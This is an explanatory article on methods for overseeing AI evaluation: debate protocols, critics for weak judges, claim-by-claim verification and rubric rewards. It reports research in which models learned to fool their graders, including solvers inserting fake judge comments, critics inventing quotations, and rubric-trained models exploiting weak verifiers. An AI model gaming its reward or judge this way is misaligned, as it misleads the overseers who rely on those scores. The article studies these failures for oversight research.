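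Without stability, a dishonest estimator could use the prover's trick in reverse. Suppose an honest prover supports a true claim with ten true subclaims, all of them necessary. The estimator says that the claim is certainly false, but gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. It is completely wrong about the claim, but the prover recovers only 0.1 by objecting that 90% is too low for any one subclaim. The estimator gave the same probabilities when the prover was lying, so nobody can tell from them who is honest.

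The protocol deals with this by making each round's reward ρ times the previous one. If the argument is stable, the honest prover gains more by exposing the estimator than it lost in earlier rounds. But because the early rewards are small, telling an honest prover from a dishonest one takes more debates, roughly in proportion to ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, three rounds take about 64 debates. If every claim needs all ten of its subclaims, three rounds take about 1,000, which is no better than picking a path at random.

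This July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The new one uses the chance of error in each subclaim separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three authors, found and fixed the mistake.

The protocol still rejects some correct arguments. If the prover knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, it will lose on average, even if both sides know the claim is true. Long mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step can invalidate them. The researchers suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They don't know how many questions have stable arguments in practice.

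Critics admire the mathematics but think the practical problem remains. Rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated was always a safe option. Barnes and Christiano had asked how to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and delicate, and the new protocol rejects both. Another worry is that the prover writes the subclaims. If people tend to believe cheerful sentences and doubt gloomy ones, the prover can word its subclaims to exploit this, and a well-informed estimator will lose points for disagreeing with the human judge.

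### Adding a critic to a weak judge

Experiments have mostly tested the simpler question of whether a judge does better when an opponent criticises the answer. Early studies often used reading-comprehension questions and hid the passage from the judge, with mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear benefit from training the debaters. In the main studies of 2026, the judge sees the whole problem but is weaker than the model it judges.

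In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In one version, the judge read a solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the other, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour, while the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

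Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge, declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained fake judge comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and then stayed there.

| How the solver earned its reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
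|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the two extra points, because on an open-ended task nobody would know when accuracy had peaked and when to stop training.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. When it could write as much as it liked, it won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. It still quibbled about the wording of problems, whether they told it to be fair or to attack. In a summary published under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. They accept that it may lie, because only the solver's first answer matters once training is over. But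 they worry that the word limit also keeps the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. A lying critic would be a bigger problem for factored evaluation, because the judge of a larger question has to rely on the answers to the smaller ones.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. The critic now routinely invented quotations, which Ought's rules had forbidden. Letting the solver answer the critic made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the stronger judge with a critic. With the stronger judge, the solver's answer had made no difference.

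Two of their side experiments come closer to Ought's ideas, and both did worse than the judge alone. In one, the judge compared two solutions, as Ought's judges did, and the solver learned to exploit these comparisons even faster. In the other, the solver had to write its work in short numbered steps. The results suggest that dividing up an answer isn't enough to protect a judge. They don't show that factored evaluation would fail, because neither experiment had a critic or passed the steps to separate judges.

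Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training any models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In debates, a critic first stated whether it agreed with the answer and why. The score in the table gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached the right verdict.

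| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
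| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add mathematics problems and conclude that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability for debate to help.

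The first criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts. The research group Arcadia Alignment found something similar in 2026 when it generated many answers and criticisms and picked those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, picking the answers the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Picking the most effective criticisms as well made no measurable difference. Adding a reply to the critic helped with programming and logic puzzles but hurt with formal proofs. These results came from only 28 questions, partly because each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500.

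All of these studies test whether an opposing critic helps a judge who sees the whole problem and the whole answer. None of them repeatedly breaks a disputed subclaim into smaller ones. The results show that a critic can make a weak judge harder to fool, which is encouraging for any method that relies on a rival expert. But they don't show whether many judges who each see a small piece would do as well, or whether a critic could handle an argument built to hide its flaw. Arcadia Alignment plans to study recursive splitting next.

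In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested decomposition by training a prover and an estimator, which they describe as the first attempt to do so. They used multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover broke down the claim that a certain answer was correct, the estimator gave probabilities, and a stronger language model judged the claims that were not broken down further. They trained the estimator to match the stronger model's verdicts and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors.

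Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50% even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou blame a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. Their experiment can't establish that, because the models were very small (1 to 8 billion parameters) and the trees were shallow. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The models couldn't yet divide a reading question into relevant parts, so the experiment was a poor test of whether dividing it helps. It also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol is still untested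 on the problem it was designed for.

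## Language models graded claim by claim and criterion by criterion

Deep trees of disputed claims are still a research topic, but developers now routinely grade language models by splitting each evaluation into a single layer of small judgements. They increasingly use the grades as the reward signal in training. A grader can split an answer into claims and check each one against a source, which catches false statements but not omissions. To catch omissions, somebody can instead split the standard into criteria for a grader to check one by one, though the grader will then miss any mistake that no criterion covers.

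### Splitting the answer into claims

Stuhlmüller turned to checking claims after he moved to Elicit, the company that Ought spun off. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) checks summaries for hallucinations, meaning statements that the source text doesn't support. A language model splits a summary into its main claims. A model then estimates the probability that the source supports each claim, using a separate call for each one. The method multiplies these probabilities, as if the claims were independent, and flags the summary if the product is too low.

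They tested the method on 4,000 items from a benchmark of summaries, some with subtle errors planted in them. ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate call, 63.3% when it listed and checked the claims within a single reply, and 61.2% when it reasoned about the whole summary at once. Most of the gain therefore came from isolating the claims, the part of the method closest to Ought's experiments. GPT-4 improved only from 75.5% to 76.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

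George and Stuhlmüller then applied the method to summaries of scientific abstracts. They checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the acceptances but only 66% of the rejections. They scaled down its hallucination counts accordingly and estimated that GPT-4's own summaries contained 0.84 hallucinations on average. This fell to 0.46 after the model revised the summaries in response to criticism of the rejected claims. Asking GPT-4 to correct itself without splitting the summary had increased the number of detected errors. But the same kind of check supplied the criticism and counted the remaining errors, so an error it always missed would have gone undetected both times.

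George and Stuhlmüller considered their method effectively the same as Chain-of-Verification, which another group published at about the same time. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, plans questions to check the draft's facts, answers those questions independently and revises the draft.

These methods break evaluation into small pieces, as the 2019 procedure did, but drop most of its other features, including the rival expert who argued the other side and the further subquestions about doubtful claims. In factored verification, the checker also has the source text, which Ought's judges lacked.

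### From a prompt to a score

A rubric instead splits the standard into criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. Besides the holistic and analytic rubrics teachers use for essays, it describes atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Most of the systems below use atomic rubrics.

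Suppose a patient asks a language model, "I wear glasses. Should I have laser eye surgery?" An eye doctor has written five criteria for this prompt without seeing any answer. The model replies that surgery would probably cost her less than glasses over ten years, that many patients have dry eyes afterwards, and that contact lenses are another option. A second model, the verifier, grades the reply.

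| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that dry eyes are common after surgery | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Says that she needs an examination to find out whether surgery would suit her | 7 | No | 0 |
| Compares the cost of surgery with the cost of glasses | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Mentions contact lenses | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Says that the surgery carries no risk | −8 | No | 0 |

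The answer earns 15 of 22 possible points under the usual weighted sum, a score of 0.68. If it had also said that the surgery carries no risk, it would have scored 7/22, or 0.32. But if it had falsely added that the surgery prevents cataracts, it would still have scored 0.68, because no criterion covers cataracts.

The verifier needs very little medical knowledge here, because the doctor put hers into the criteria. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes it a rule to write rubrics this way, with the necessary knowledge in the criteria. A verifier can easily tell whether an answer explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, but has to know the science if the criterion asks only for a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands.

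Precise criteria are hard to write for a broad request such as "explain machine learning", because good answers can differ so much. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrite such prompts as narrower scenarios before writing the rubrics. Their model scored 71.0 on hard prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark before it was trained with rubrics as the reward. Training with rubrics for the original prompts lowered the score to 68.6, while training with the rewritten prompts raised it to 76.5. The improvement carried over to broader requests.

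Some criteria don't need a model's judgement. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a model extracts a value, such as a time, from the answer without seeing the correct value, and code compares the two. A judge model handles only the criteria that code can't. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, training with this system averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more than training that checked answers by code alone.

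### Rubrics by physicians and paper authors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with a rubric written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. It applied 41,180 criteria in total, with a median of 12 per summary and a range of 2 to 48.

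GPT-4.1 does the marking in the original set-up. OpenAI compared the model's marks with 60,896 marks by physicians and reported a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of the F1 scores for criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on a sample and got 0.707. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of cases, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

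The comparison covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. But 85% of the 41,180 criteria used on Google's summaries were specific to one conversation, and the 0.709 doesn't directly measure how well the grader handles those.

Physicians don't agree closely with each other either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 marks, which came from 186 of the benchmark's 262 physicians. At least two physicians marked each criterion on each answer, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and differences between criteria explained only 15.8%. Nearly all the rest depended on the particular case.

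Much of the disagreement therefore remains after the standard is split into yes-or-no questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The effect of missing context explains only about 3% of the variation, but it is consistent with Ought's trouble with short quotations from film reviews.

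Developers still use HealthBench. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists it among the company's measures of progress. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Qwen reported scores of 60.2 for its Qwen3.8-Max, 55.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.4 for Claude Opus 4.8, so all three models missed a large share of the available points.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the trees of factored evaluation. It tested AI agents on reproducing the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. One author of each paper helped write its rubric, which took several weeks. Each rubric starts with whether the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the levels below divide this into increasingly specific requirements. The 20 trees end in 8,316 yes-or-no criteria, about 416 per paper. The writers kept splitting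 requirements until they thought an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

A grader marks only the requirements at the bottom level. Each higher requirement's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a paper has two main contributions with weights of 3 and 1, and the agent scores 0.6 and 0.2 on them, the total is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2)/4 = 0.5. The agent never sees the rubric, which makes it harder to work only towards the marks.

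People needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, at about $66 per attempt. It marks each criterion separately, but first reads the paper, the entire rubric and the ten most relevant files, whereas Ought's judges had a few hundred characters to read. Measured against human marks on five partial reproductions, none of which was designed to fool the grader, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random marking.

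The best agent in 2025, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting their best of three attempts at each paper. In August 2026, Qwen reported 93.0 for Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8 for Claude Fable 5, but these scores are from Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test.

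In Code-Dev, the grader checks whether the code looks right but never runs it. The closest earlier result is therefore o1's 43.4% on the same version, not the 21.0%, and even that comparison is loose because the graders differ. Models have plainly become much better at writing the code, but it is less clear how much better they have become at reproducing results, since Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions. When the score is as high as 93%, the grader's errors could also account for much of the remaining gap to 100%, or hide part of it.

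### Legal answers and a single score

The comparison most favourable to splitting over a single score comes from law. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called DeCE on questions about US law, each with a reference answer written by legal editors. DeCE divides the language model's answer into claims and measures precision as the share that the editors' answer supports. It also divides the editors' answer into criteria and measures recall as the share that the language model's answer meets.

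In one of their examples, the editors' answer supports four of six claims, so precision is 0.67, and the language model meets three of four criteria, so recall is 0.75. The two combine into a single number, F2, which gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) ≈ 0.73.

Lawyers marked 100 answers, and the researchers measured how closely the scores from several automatic methods correlated with the lawyers' marks. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement on which answers were better and by how much.

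| Automatic method | Correlation with the lawyers |
|---|---|
| DeCE: claims and criteria | 0.78 |
| GPTScore: general dimensions | 0.48 |
| G-Eval: general dimensions | 0.42 |
| RAGChecker: claims only | 0.38 |
| One overall score | 0.35 |

The gap between 0.78 and 0.35 is large, but the lawyers also assessed precision and recall separately, and their marks were F2 scores that combined the two. The comparison therefore favours methods that do the same. It doesn't show that DeCE would match a lawyer's overall opinion of an answer better than a single score would. Only one lawyer marked each answer, so it's also unknown how well two lawyers would have agreed.

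RAGChecker also splits answers into claims and reports precision and recall, but it did barely better than the single score. Yu and colleagues think this is because it treats all claims alike, whereas lawyers distinguish what an answer must contain from what merely supports it. If so, most of DeCE's advantage comes from drawing criteria from an expert's answer, and splitting alone adds little. A language model can write those criteria reasonably well from the expert's answer. When experts reviewed 979 of them, they changed about 12%, discarded 0.7% and added 2%.

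Splitting the evaluation can also make a reward worse. In the medical training experiment with three combining rules, one overall score for the whole list produced better answers than adding up separate scores for the same criteria. Claim checking barely helped GPT-4, and rubrics for broad prompts made Zhang and colleagues' model slightly worse. These studies made somewhat different comparisons, but together they suggest that splitting helps most when the grader is weak and the pieces contain expert knowledge.

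### What models learn from a weak verifier

A verifier's errors matter more in training than in testing, because a model trained to raise its score will learn to exploit them. In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from such errors. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. They did this once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else.

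Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected. This measure is conservative because a credit counted as genuine if even one of the three models approved it.

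| Training verifier | Subject | Agreement with the three judges before training | New credits that all three judges rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

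Before training, the weak verifier wrongly gave credit in about 10% of its medical verdicts, but by the end of training nearly two-thirds of the model's new credits in medicine were false. Part of that rise would occur even if the model exploited the verifier no more than before, because as real improvement slows, false credits make up a larger share of the new ones. But the weak verifier's scores kept climbing while the three judges' scores levelled off, so the model was learning something that raised only its own verifier's scores. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

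The difference also appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.316 at the last measurement and was still improving.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 false credits and sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples here illustrate the three kinds with the eye surgery question.

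- **Partial credit (36%).** A criterion asks for several things, and the verifier accepts an answer with only some of them. An answer says that dry eyes are common but leaves out how long they last.
- **Reading between the lines (35%).** The verifier credits something that the answer never states. An answer tells the patient to "see a specialist", and the verifier takes this to mean an examination of whether surgery would suit her.
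- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required point. It discusses eye discomfort in general when the criterion asks about dryness after surgery.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same. Smaller criteria should help with partial credit, since a criterion that asks for only one thing can't be half met, but they would help less with the other two kinds of error.

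A weak verifier might also be harder to exploit if it marked each criterion in a separate call, as HealthBench's grader does. ChatGPT had checked claims much better in separate calls. The verifiers in this study marked a whole rubric in one reply, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test separate calls.

The researchers did find a warning sign that needs no outside judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and the researchers then calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the two likelihoods shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four runs, this measure correlated with the three judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, it stopped improving midway through training, though nothing in the training score indicated a problem.

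### Judges who never saw the rubric

A better verifier can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong judges compare the model's answers from before and after its medical training, which used the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but they preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't.

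The judges also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale without the rubric. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. Training with the weak verifier reduced overall quality more than twice as much. Even in the best of the four runs, on science with the strong verifier, judges without the rubric preferred the trained model only 37.6% of the time.

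The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to mistakes it should avoid. During training, the model went from including 27.6% of what its answers should contain to 42.5%, but it got slightly worse at avoiding the listed mistakes. Its answers also became much longer and contained more false statements. Nobody can list every false statement that a longer answer about eye surgery might make, though it's easy to list the facts that a good one should contain.

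Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as a correlation. They didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties, which would have tested the explanation directly, and they ran each training set-up only once. The judges without the rubric were language models, so they may dislike long answers more than patients do. The imbalance also appears in rubrics written by people. HealthBench's physicians gave 76.1% of the weight to what an answer should contain, and judges without a rubric preferred the original model on HealthBench's questions too.

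### Cheap verifiers that worked

Four months later, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich and Handshake AI reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on legal and financial questions, using a dozen verifiers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the results.

Models trained with an inexpensive verifier, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best verifier for each test. Marking 1,000 HealthBench answers cost about $0.45 with Gemma, compared with $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing the cheapest verifier that was at least 80% accurate cost even less and lost 2.7 points on average. On the full mix of HealthBench questions, this choice lost 6.2 points and achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

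A verifier's agreement with the three strong models only roughly predicted how well training would go. On hard HealthBench questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score of 0.76 and was among the best verifiers to train with. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 score, but a copy of Qwen3 8B trained with it as the verifier ended up worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues don't explain why. The result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models gain least from checking their own answers, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single small model.

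The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A cheap verifier can still be a strong one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, the small and very cheap GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the strong judges on about 90% of medical criteria, nearly as often as the verifier they called strong. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier their model exploited, is an older model. Plesner and colleagues also found that a really poor verifier left their smallest model well below its starting score.

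Their training was also shorter, using at most about 12,100 prompts, counting repeats, while Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 medical prompts five times. If a model exploits its verifier more as training continues, it would have had less time to do so here. The three strong models marked the results with the same kind of rubrics as in training, so the study couldn't detect answers that satisfy a rubric but are worse overall. Plesner and colleagues say they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. Their results are a good reason not to pay for an expensive verifier, but they don't show that rubric scores are safe to maximise.

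### Questions written before the answer

Like Ought's 2019 picture, rubric training has an expert that works for a score and a judge, often a weaker model, that decides small questions about the expert's answer. The two setups differ in who asks the questions and when.

Whoever writes a rubric has to know beforehand what a good answer contains. The physicians, paper authors and legal editors did know, at least roughly. But factored evaluation was meant for questions where only the people or machines being evaluated know. A language model can write the rubric instead, but then someone has to judge the rubric, which is another open-ended task.

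PaperBench's trees resemble those in factored evaluation, but every attempt at a given paper is graded on the same questions, about 416 of them, and the grader judges only those at the bottom level. Ought's judges choose their subquestions after reading the answers, so if an answer claimed that laser surgery prevents cataracts, a judge could ask whether that is true. A fixed rubric would include that question only if its author had expected the mistake.

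Some developers now revise rubrics during training. Chen and colleagues describe methods that add or change criteria as a model's behaviour changes, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for the gaps they found. If the model starts inventing benefits of surgery, a new criterion can penalise that in the next round. But by then training has already rewarded some of the inventions, and a person or model must notice them before the criterion can be added. A judge who asks her own subquestions can catch a new kind of mistake the first time it appears, if she or the rival expert recognises it as a mistake.
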